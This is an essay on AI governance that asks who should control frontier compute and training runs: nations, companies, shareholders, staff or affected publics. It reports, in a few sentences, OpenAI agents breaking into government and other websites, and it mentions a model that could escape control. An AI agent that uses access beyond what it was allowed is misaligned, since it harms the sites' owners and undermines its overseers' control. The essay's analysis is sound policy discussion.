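Countries that cannot build enough compute alone can pool it. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) argues that every country except the United States and China depends on one or both of them for AI. It argues that a shared cluster would make this dependence reversible, though it would not end it. If a foreign supplier withdrew, as Anthropic did when it took two models offline worldwide after a US order in June 2026, members could move their most important services to the shared machines and negotiate from a stronger position. They would also need usable models, because chips alone cannot replace a model that its owner has withdrawn.

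Pooling has also been slow. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its AI Gigafactories, a plan to support large clusters across the EU. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a year later, nobody had started building one. OpenAI's site in Abilene also received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025, and by that December it was running about 100,000 of them.

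They propose a wider coalition of democracies, led by the United States, whose members would speed up one another's investments, study AI safety together and adopt common rules for reporting incidents. They argue that the United States needs partners because its electricity supply is limited and local opposition to data centres is growing. Partners would get investment and, they hope, a say when governments write the rules for AI.

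Pax Silica is the nearest thing to such a coalition so far, although it is not limited to democracies. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to coordinate the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished models. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its declaration at the start, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026. Yew and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, who says the goal is "ensuring aligned partners build the AI ecosystem of tomorrow". The declaration is not binding and gives members no vote on who gets chips. Membership has not reliably protected access to American hardware either, since Singapore signed and was still on the list of countries that need licences under the November rule.

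### Using a chokepoint

Some countries with few data centres control supplies that every data centre needs. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea has two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory. Forethought suggests that such governments could threaten to withhold supplies from a country leading in AGI until it shared its model weights. It adds that these threats become less likely if the leading project is a coalition that already includes the whole supply chain. Pax Silica, an American-led group that includes several countries that control key supplies, may have a similar effect.

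Dutch export decisions have changed what China can build, but they are better evidence of American influence over the Netherlands than of Dutch influence over AI. The Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China, and in 2023 it restricted some older machines as well. It did so largely under pressure from Washington, which had leverage because the machines contain American parts.

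China has had more success, using minerals against a stronger power. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic products, and it tightened its export controls on them in April 2025. That July, the United States let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, an AI chip it had blocked in the spring, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare earths. China tightened its controls again in October, and within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend their newest restrictions for a year. The threat remains. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule, while its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire.

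This is the clearest case of a chokepoint changing a decision about AI chips, although other trade disputes were part of the same bargain. The precedent may not help the Netherlands much, because American factories ran short of magnets within weeks, whereas existing AI clusters would keep running for years if ASML stopped selling machines. The United States could retaliate long before the shortage of new chips became serious. South Korea could apply pressure sooner by withholding memory, but its own companies would lose some of their best customers.

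### Setting conditions on a market

A country with many potential customers can also make companies meet conditions before they sell there. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Italy had little compute and no frontier developer, yet it changed how a leading company treated its users, although it did not get a say in whether OpenAI trained another model.

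The EU can threaten the loss of a much larger market, but it has had its enforcement powers for only a few months. García-Herrero and Dutta doubt that rules are enough without some compute to fall back on, because a foreign supplier can withdraw just when a country depends on it most. A government may also be unable to check that a company is complying. Since February 2026, India has required large platforms to use automated tools to find illegal material. Tech Policy Press recounts a BBC report that Instagram had still run paid advertisements that led to such material. India ordered Meta, Instagram's owner, to disable the content and explain itself within a week, but Meta itself still built and ran the detection tools.

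Control over access to its market gives a country the least influence over models that developers don't sell. If a developer kept its most capable system for its own research, a government whose only leverage was access to customers would have nothing to withhold.

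## The case for the companies, investors and staff who build AI

When a developer keeps its most capable model for its own research, people inside the company decide how to train and use it unless a law stops them. Defenders of this arrangement can appeal to ownership of the machines, the risk that investors bear, technical knowledge, or responsibility for what the company builds. These grounds often favour different people. For example, the chips may belong to a cloud company that doesn't understand the model running on them, rather than to the engineers who do.

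### Property and investment

The best argument from property is that private ownership benefits everyone. Few people would pay for a data centre if they needed strangers' permission each time they used it. Owners who waste their chips bear the cost, and when many people own chips, no single official can decide what all of them compute. These are good reasons to let owners use their chips as they choose in most cases, but not when doing so endangers others.

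Basing control on ownership of the machines would also put the wrong people in charge, from the developers' point of view. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have a claim over their training runs. The developers own their code and model weights, but that gives them no claim to the chips.

Investors have a different argument, which is the usual case for letting shareholders elect directors. Lenders, landlords and employees have contracts that fix what the company owes them, while shareholders get whatever is left, which may be nothing. Shareholders therefore lose first from bad management and have a strong reason to watch the managers.

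The case for shareholder control is weaker when a company could harm outsiders on a large scale, because shareholders cannot lose more than their investment. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a training run with a 90 per cent chance of adding $50 billion to its value and a 10 per cent chance of causing $1,000 billion of damage, of which it could pay only $100 billion. On average, its shareholders would gain $35 billion and everyone else would lose $90 billion, so shareholders who care only about money would vote for the run.

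Anthropic told prospective investors that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If bearing risk earns a say, the people who would suffer the uninsured damage have at least as good a claim as the shareholders. They are also less able to leave. Most shareholders can sell in seconds, so they lack the kind of lasting stake Ireton had in mind when he wanted to reserve the vote for men with a "permanent fixed interest" in the kingdom.

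### Knowledge and responsibility

Outsiders cannot judge a training run well without knowing what the developer knows, and some decisions may have to be made before they can learn it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) compares fast AI development to a military campaign, which depends on the judgement of commanders in the field because nobody can run it by issuing regulations.

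Developers' expertise gives them a strong claim to be consulted, and perhaps a vote on technical questions, such as whether a safety test measures what it should. It does not entitle them to set the level of risk for everyone else, because knowing how dangerous something is does not settle how much danger is acceptable. A surgeon knows the risks of an operation far better than the patient does, but the patient decides whether to have it. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy".

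Developers also do not always know better than outsiders what their own systems are doing. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, gained access to websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Görgen (2026), *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, OpenAI missed the intrusions and researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them.

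The argument from responsibility is that whoever is held responsible for a product needs enough control over it to make it safe. If a regulator dictated every detail of a training run, the developer could blame the regulator for the result. Amodei accepted this kind of responsibility when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. He promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release, and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

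But responsibility is a stronger argument for letting a developer stop than for letting it go ahead. A developer that thinks its model is unsafe should be able to hold it back, even if customers, investors or a government want it, but that doesn't entitle the developer to release a model it thinks is safe over everyone else's objections. Being responsible also means answering to somebody, so a company that claims a say because it is responsible has to accept that courts, regulators or an independent body may judge what it did.

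### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom has the most detailed proposal for leaving AI development with companies. His model, open global investment, would keep the first AGI in private hands but let people all over the world own part of it. The model could have one leading company or several, in any capable country, but he mostly describes an American version with a single firm, which he calls AGI Corp.

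AGI Corp would sell shares to individuals, pension funds, charities and governments everywhere, including governments that the United States regards as rivals. No country could own more than some high limit, perhaps 20 per cent. Shares could come in classes with equal rights to profit but different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, and some Class C shares might go to founders.

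The company would decide what to develop, whom to sell it to and at what price. Shareholders would influence those decisions by voting. Bostrom expects them to care about more than profit, since AGI would also change the world they live in. If AGI Corp were a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, other governments could also sue it in American courts for neglecting that purpose.

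The US government, as host, would keep the power to tax the company, ban a product, vet staff and halt development until the company met safety standards. It would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom sees this as a division of power in which the company and the government check each other, provided that the company does not become strong enough to defy its host.

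Investors might doubt the government's promises, so Bostrom suggests ways to make them harder to break. Congress could write the promises into law and treaties. The company could hold intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries and put data centres in several countries, where the US government could not easily seize them. Politicians and rich people who owned shares would have personal reasons to resist a seizure.

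He also describes a technical safeguard. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the company's American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to shut the data centres down.

Bostrom argues that letting people around the world own shares in an AI company would include more people than a "Manhattan Project for AGI" run by the US government alone. A national project would leave out the 95.8 per cent of the world's people who live outside the United States. He compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. A project shared equally among all Americans would have a coefficient of about 0.96. The estimate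 for share ownership around the world is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal but still extremely so. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the benefits further, and charities or governments could buy shares for people too poor to invest.

Bostrom also thinks his model is more practical, because company law already exists, private investors would supply the money, and those now running AI companies would object less than they would to nationalisation. A "CERN for AGI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, would need a new organisation and huge public funding, and would have trouble keeping secrets with staff from many countries. Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which member countries invested and voted, is closer to his model, but it had no role for private investors with a personal interest in protecting the project. He grants that countries might see an Intelsat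 for AGI as more legitimate than a foreign company, and would probably pay less US tax on their share of the profits.

### Objections to the model

Some critics object that open investment would bring enormous wealth to founders and early investors who, they say, made a catastrophe more likely by racing to build AGI. Bostrom answers that these people acted under the existing rules, which do not penalise anyone for adding to such risks, and that governments should not confiscate their gains afterwards. He would accept higher taxes on the very largest fortunes, as long as the rates stayed well below 100 per cent. This answers a demand for punishment better than the worry about incentives, because a promise to protect future gains from AGI gives people a reason to pursue them now.

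Another objection is that no government can bind itself for long. China restricts foreign investment and has a lot of control over its companies, and a future American president might seize AGI Corp despite an earlier president's promises. Bostrom replies that this makes the model harder to carry out but no less desirable, and that investors still trust the United States enough to buy its bonds. But a country loses little by keeping its word to bondholders, while keeping its word to AGI Corp might mean giving up control of the most powerful technology in the world.

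Critics also complain that the model would change little and would not pause AI development. Bostrom presents it as a feasible arrangement for the period before superintelligence, to be compared with other feasible ones. He agrees that a pause would need a different proposal.

His safeguards for investors may also conflict with the government's power to protect the public. A government that halted a training run for a year could wipe out much of the company's value without taking any shares. Investors might call that expropriation, and if a treaty protected them, they could demand compensation. Countries with keys might stop the data centres to protect their investments from a safety rule. Politicians who owned shares would have a reason to oppose a cap on training as well as nationalisation.

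### Who controls the leading developers

Two of the leading developers belong to publicly traded companies that one or two people control. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes through special shares, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, so he can choose the directors who are supposed to supervise him. Google DeepMind has no shareholders of its own and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, where the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have ten votes for each of their special shares and together hold just over half of the votes.

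OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation then owned about 26 per cent of it, slightly less than Microsoft did, but can appoint and dismiss all its directors. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee could halt the release of a model. At first, the boards of the Foundation and the business had nearly the same members, so the Foundation was largely supervising itself. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement because the company's structure made its shares hard to sell at a good price.

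Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a more complicated division of control. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four can normally decide the result. If they cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the other shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

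Suppose the board considers delaying a training run. The four directors the trust elected can outvote the other three, and ordinary shareholders have no part in the decision. If the trustees disliked the result, they could replace their directors. They could not dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they could elect directors who would.

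The trust's independence has always had limits. Its designers called it a "modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), and they let a large majority of stockholders override it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the company's 2026 prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

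The founders' special share lapses after a transition period if fewer than three of them remain, while the trust can continue. Until then, the founders keep their majority however many new shares the company sells. Anthropic justified this by describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). This argument appeals to expertise and responsibility, but the people making it chose themselves as stewards. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the structure with older ones, including that of the New York Times, whose controlling family elects most of the directors, an arrangement meant to protect the newspaper's independence.

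Anthropic's listing was at most a small step towards Bostrom's model. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for ordinary investors. But it offered only 980 million of its roughly 13 billion shares, so ordinary investors could buy at most about 1.5 per cent of the company. If people around the world held the public's 49.9 per cent of the votes as unequally as they hold stocks in general, the Gini coefficient for all votes, including the founders', would be between 0.95 and 0.96. Founder control would therefore cancel nearly all of the advantage that Bostrom calculated over an American national project.

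Anthropic's largest outside investors also have little formal say. Amazon and Google each had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and thezvi notes that both get shares without ordinary voting rights. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Several of these companies can still influence Anthropic because it needs their chips and data centres.

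### What the companies decided alone in 2026

No outside body could have stopped Anthropic from cutting short its six-week training delay in November, or OpenAI from ending its September pause. The delay and the pause show that a developer can act responsibly at some cost to itself. Anthropic has $69.8 billion in compute and other commitments due within a year, or about $8 billion for every six weeks, though the delay did not waste all of that because the chips could do other work.

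Competition limits how long one company will wait. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes Amodei's view that slowing down for "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. According to thezvi, Anthropic committed in its prospectus to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but treated a general slowdown as a matter for the whole industry. Its six-week delay a few weeks later went further than the prospectus, but was much shorter than the year or two Amodei described.

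The US government has mostly encouraged companies to supervise themselves. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, did not sign.

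Under the one-page Accord, each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promises to work with an independent auditor or evaluator and to have a board committee oversee the process. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. They add that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

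The companies still make nearly all the important decisions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company therefore picks its own auditor and decides what counts as a failure and whether to continue training after one. Görgen criticises the Accord because no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that breaks its promises.

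Officials and the signatories met on 3 December to set dates. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards for them to check. The dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but the meeting added no penalty.

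The companies may soon write more of the rules themselves. Görgen describes talks since July between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about a private standards body, which would define, among other things, how developers report incidents. OpenAI's record on reporting incidents is a reason for doubt. It learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Companies' expertise is a reason to let them help draft reporting rules, but they also have an interest in avoiding embarrassment, which is a reason to let somebody else approve and enforce the rules.

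### Staff who can refuse to work

Employees often know about a danger before their directors do, but they can only give advice and do not control the company's decisions. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff warned managers about poor monitoring of new models during testing, months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

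Staff therefore have a claim to more than a chance to make suggestions. They could have a right to take a warning to the board or a regulator and receive an answer, without risking their jobs. California's transparency law already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. But employees' knowledge doesn't give them a right to decide for the public, and neither does their employer's. Employees who own shares also have money at stake.

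Anthropic gives its staff a small formal say. Employees other than the founders can hold special shares that carry votes on a narrow set of matters, and thezvi writes that an employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. An early employee who has a lot of stock to pledge can therefore have far more votes than a new colleague who knows just as much about safety. These votes may help overrule the trust, but they do not let staff decide whether a training run starts.

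Staff have informal power because they are hard to replace. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and over $6.6 million in revenue per employee in the previous 12 months, so even a short strike could be expensive. An open letter, such as "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, can bring a dispute to public attention, but it puts much more pressure on managers if they believe the signatories will stop work.

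Staff have won disputes this way before. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and a few resigned. Google let the contract expire.

In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned and brought him back, and he returned within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt, and they were not demanding more caution. Their threat was credible because nearly everyone joined it and Microsoft had offered them jobs. An engineer who refuses on her own to work on a dangerous model has much less power, since her manager can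 usually give the work to someone else.

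## The case for everyone affected

Most people's claim to a say is that other people's decisions about compute affect them. They do not work for a frontier developer, own shares in one or control any chips, so they cannot put pressure on a company the way an engineer can by threatening to leave if it ignores her warnings.

### Being affected and being subjected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) introduces it with a novel in which a Texas billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but only Americans can vote for a government able to stop him. A company that trains a frontier model in one country and sells it everywhere puts foreigners in much the same position.

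The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone bound by a rule or coerced under it. Rainborough's argument at Putney anticipated this principle. Miller (2020) argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that it better explains why people need a vote. A law backed by threats opens some options in a person's life and closes others, and a vote gives some protection against rulers who would abuse the power to make such laws.

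The principle can reach beyond a country's citizens. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, starts from the premise that a state must justify its coercion democratically to everyone it coerces. He holds that coercion always needs such a justification, because even a mild threat subjects one person to another's will. States use force and threats at the border against foreigners as well as citizens, so he concludes that foreigners should help decide how a border is run.

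Suppose a developer in California plans a large training run at a data centre it rents in Indiana, and intends to sell the model worldwide. The all-affected principle would give a say to the data centre's neighbours, future customers, and workers whose jobs the model might take. If the model could escape control or help someone build a weapon, everyone else would have a say too. On the usual reading, each person would have one vote.

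The result is very different under the all-subjected principle, because nobody outside the company has to obey its decision to start the run. Outsiders get a say only over laws about training. If Congress required a licence for the run, everyone living under American law would have a claim to an equal vote on that requirement, including resident foreigners who cannot vote now. If the law also applied abroad, as the November chip rule does, more people would have a claim. Abizadeh's argument would include a Malaysian data-centre owner who needs an American licence. Miller would ask whether the law really shapes the owner's life, since for him being liable in theory under a foreign law is not enough. He would also prefer states to stop making laws that apply so far abroad and to deal with each other by agreement.

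It seems odd to give a say to a company that is refused a licence but not to a person the model might kill. A defender of the all-subjected principle can reply that everyone under American law is already subject to the property rules that protect the training run, since the police would remove protesters who tried to unplug the machines. This would give the whole American population a say, but it would still leave out most of the people in danger.

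### Influence in proportion to stakes

Neither principle settles how much say each person should get. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how differently the options would affect their flourishing. Strong feelings do not count as stakes, and money counts only to the extent that it affects how well someone's life goes. Equal votes suit a general election, where everybody has roughly the same amount at stake. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people who would be barely affected overrule those with far more at stake.

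Imagine 100 people vote on the training run. Sixty would each gain 1 unit of well-being from better services, ten would each lose 8 because the model would take their work, and thirty would notice no difference. The run wins 60 to 10 if votes count equally, but loses 80 to 60 if they are weighted by stakes, which matches the total losses and gains.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this result. Let I(x) be how well off a person would be under option x, and let f be a function that rises ever more slowly, so that the same gain counts for more the worse off a person is. In a vote between x and y, each person's weight is the size of the difference between f(I(x)) and f(I(y)). If everyone votes for their own interests, the weighted majority always picks the option with the higher total of f. If f is the square root, someone who would fall from 16 to 9 has a weight of 1 (4 minus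 3), and someone who would rise from 100 to 121 also has a weight of 1 (11 minus 10). The poorer person's loss of 7 therefore cancels the richer person's gain of 21.

For the run in Indiana, the weights depend on which decision people are making. Suppose, for illustration, that the run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, and that the average person has 40 years left to live. Each person on Earth then stands to lose an average of 0.004 years, or about a day and a half. Suppose also that pollution from the site's gas turbines would shorten the lives of 10,000 neighbours by a year each. If we weigh years of life equally, a neighbour has 250 times as much influence as a person far away. But the neighbours have 10,000 years at stake in total, against 32 million for the world, so they would have about 0.03 per cent of the votes on whether the run takes place. They would have nearly all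 the votes on where to put the data centre, because the chance of catastrophe is the same at any site.

*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) defends setting the weights separately for each decision in this way. It rejects Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca's scheme, in which everyone in the world gets the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. Under that scheme, a neighbour who used her votes on the data centre would have fewer left for everything else.

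Angell and Huseby argue that weighting votes by stakes need not favour founders and investors with billions at risk, because a large sum of money is not necessarily a large interest. A billionaire who loses one investment may live much as before, while a poor community that loses its land may not. They admit that some rich people would still get more votes than some poor people. Other critics object to unequal votes as such. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who holds that any procedure that gives people a say should give them an equal one. The paper itself defends weights that follow real differences in stakes.

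Measuring the stakes is a more serious difficulty. The developer would point to the patients its model might cure, while its critics would point to the people it might kill. If experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand, the weights based on those estimates differ by as much. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that their principle doesn't provide a ready-made voting method. It may work best as a guide to which body should make each decision.

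### When a decision could affect anyone

Democracies face a boundary problem. A group cannot decide its membership by vote until someone has decided who may vote, and putting that question to a vote raises the same problem again. The all-affected principle was meant to settle membership without a vote. But Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected depends on which option wins, which depends on who votes. He concluded that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. As Fung and Gray summarise his position, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

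*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* calls Goodin's reading of the principle the only coherent one, but argues that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries. His reading would give about 8 billion people a vote on the training run in Indiana. Brighouse and Fleurbaey are less troubled by such results, and think decisions with worldwide consequences call for some kind of world government.

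Counting only the most important interests would shrink the group. *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* limits the principle to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. This would exclude a customer who dislikes a chatbot's tone but include a worker whose occupation may disappear. But everyone has an essential interest in survival, so the limit narrows the group only if the training run carries no credible risk of catastrophe.

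Miller denies that being affected by a decision normally gives anyone a right to take part in it. Job candidates have a lot at stake, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They are entitled to have their merits fairly considered. Similarly, *Who Should Decide?* (2024) discusses Robert Nozick's example of rejected suitors, who get no vote on whom someone else marries. It argues that people's interests bear more on how a decision should be made than on who should make it.

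These examples all concern people who fail to get something they had no right to. A translator who loses customers to a new model is in a similar position, since she had no right to keep them, though she may still have a claim to help. But someone whom the run exposes to a risk of death is not, because that person could lose something already theirs.

Miller also suggests dividing the problem into who decides, where a decision applies, and which issues a body may decide, and notes that any of the three can change. For the run in Indiana, the county could decide on land and water, and Congress on taxes and help for displaced workers. An international body could decide only the maximum risk that any run may impose on outsiders, so a worldwide vote on the developer's training data would be unnecessary.

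A right to be heard or to contest a decision is a weaker demand than a right to vote on it. Goodin (2010) observes in *Global democracy* that countries limited arbitrary rule and found ways to hold rulers to account long before everyone could vote, and that global democracy might begin the same way. For a training run, such a right could require the developer to announce the run, publish its risk assessment, accept objections from anyone and answer them with reasons. An organisation in Kenya or Peru could object on behalf of millions of people.

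A company can listen to objections and proceed anyway. Speakers at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit warned that including communities in discussions without giving them any authority does not change who holds power, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Policy Debate Turns to Power and Enforcement*. A right to contest a training run would therefore need an independent reviewer who could send the decision back or stop the run.

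### Public input, from advice to control

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people by lot so that the group resembles the population, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and ask them for a decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) calls the question put to the assembly its remit. Whoever writes the remit has a lot of power, because an assembly asked how a chatbot should discuss religion cannot decide to stop a training run.

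Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework ranks arrangements by how much of a decision an authority, such as a company, has handed to a democratic process. Their example is a set of rules on AI persuasion, but the levels apply equally well to decisions about training runs.

| Level | Role of the democratic process | What it would mean for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company decides alone |
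| 1 | Advises when asked | An assembly recommends safety conditions, and the company decides what to do with them |
| 2 | Writes a decision that holds by default | The conditions apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The conditions apply and the company has no veto |
| 4 | Starts automatically | Any run above a fixed size triggers a binding assembly |
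| 5 | Governs the whole system | Public bodies also decide which runs need an assembly and how it works |

A company could be at different levels for different decisions, and a higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process is risky if the participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, or if outsiders can manipulate them.

The best-known trial is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, submitted 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The organisers merged duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result, then compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's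 model showed less bias across nine social categories. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released.

The trial is good evidence that ordinary people can write principles that work in training. But it was still at Level 1, because Anthropic chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. Nobody asked the participants whether the company should train a larger model.

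Publicly owned or funded compute lets people outside the big companies make some decisions of their own. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) sorts government schemes into four types: general supercomputers, clusters built for AI, networks of smaller sites, and vouchers to spend with commercial providers. Typically, ministers set the budget and purpose, the operators choose among applicants, and the successful applicants decide what to compute. Most schemes serve researchers, so taxpayers get no say in how to use the machines they fund. Vouchers may simply subsidise the cloud companies that already dominate the market.

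Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the example of groups that manage a resource together without a private owner or a regulator in charge. The economist Elinor Ostrom studied long-lived examples, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, and found eight features they tend to share. In a shared computing cluster, the members would know exactly who may use it, and each member's use would be in proportion to their contribution. Most members could help change the rules. Monitors would answer to the members, and penalties would start small, perhaps with a lower place in the queue. Members would have an inexpensive way to settle disputes, the state would recognise their right to organise, and local groups could join into larger ones.

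A commons answers to its members, however, and its models may affect people who are not members. Villagers who manage a fishery well may still pollute the river for a town downstream. The members of a shared cluster could agree unanimously on a training run that endangers everyone else.

In 2021 and 2022, BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, built a language model using public compute and shared control. The French state gave it time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris, and working groups of volunteers chose the data, languages and licence. The model, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and anyone could download it. Training it took roughly 4 × 10²³ operations, about 1/250 of the reporting threshold in the revoked American order. The project showed that a large group without an owner can complete a training run, but it gave its members no influence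 over the much larger runs at private companies.

### Communities that host data centres

Unlike most people affected by AI development, local residents have a government that can refuse to allow a data centre. In the United States, a city or county can usually decline to rezone land, extend water supplies or grant tax breaks. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, credits local activists with pausing data-centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. It also argues that companies have shown little evidence of lasting benefits to host communities, because their forecasts often mix permanent jobs with short-term construction work.

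Local opposition has had mixed results. In September 2025 Google withdrew a plan for a data centre in Indianapolis shortly before the council was due to vote. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large project that wanted city water, but the developer moved ahead outside the city with a design that needed less water. Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for a data centre campus that OpenAI and Oracle would use. After the developer sued, the township settled and let the project go ahead. The AI Now Institute reports that Memphis residents objected to pollution from xAI's data centre near historically Black neighbourhoods that already had high risks of cancer and asthma. The county still granted a permit for 15 gas turbines in July 2025.

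Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of that sum was for projects that were delayed, and the total is small compared with what companies spend on chips and data centres. But delays are expensive, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues showed with their model.

A town can block a data centre, but it has no say over what the chips compute, and the developer can train the same model elsewhere. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to remove that option within the United States. In December 2025 he called for a national moratorium on building AI data centres, to give democracy "a chance to catch up", and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez put forward a bill to impose one until Congress passes safeguards. A national halt would replace local vetoes with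 a decision by elected representatives about the pace of AI. But it would leave existing clusters running, and some construction would probably move abroad, where Americans have no vote.

### What people say they want

Polls suggest that most Americans want more caution, though the wording matters. In a 2025 survey, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slows AI development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. About 80 per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop it, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Few people would reject "proven safe" as a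 standard in a poll, so the answers are weak evidence of how much risk respondents would accept.

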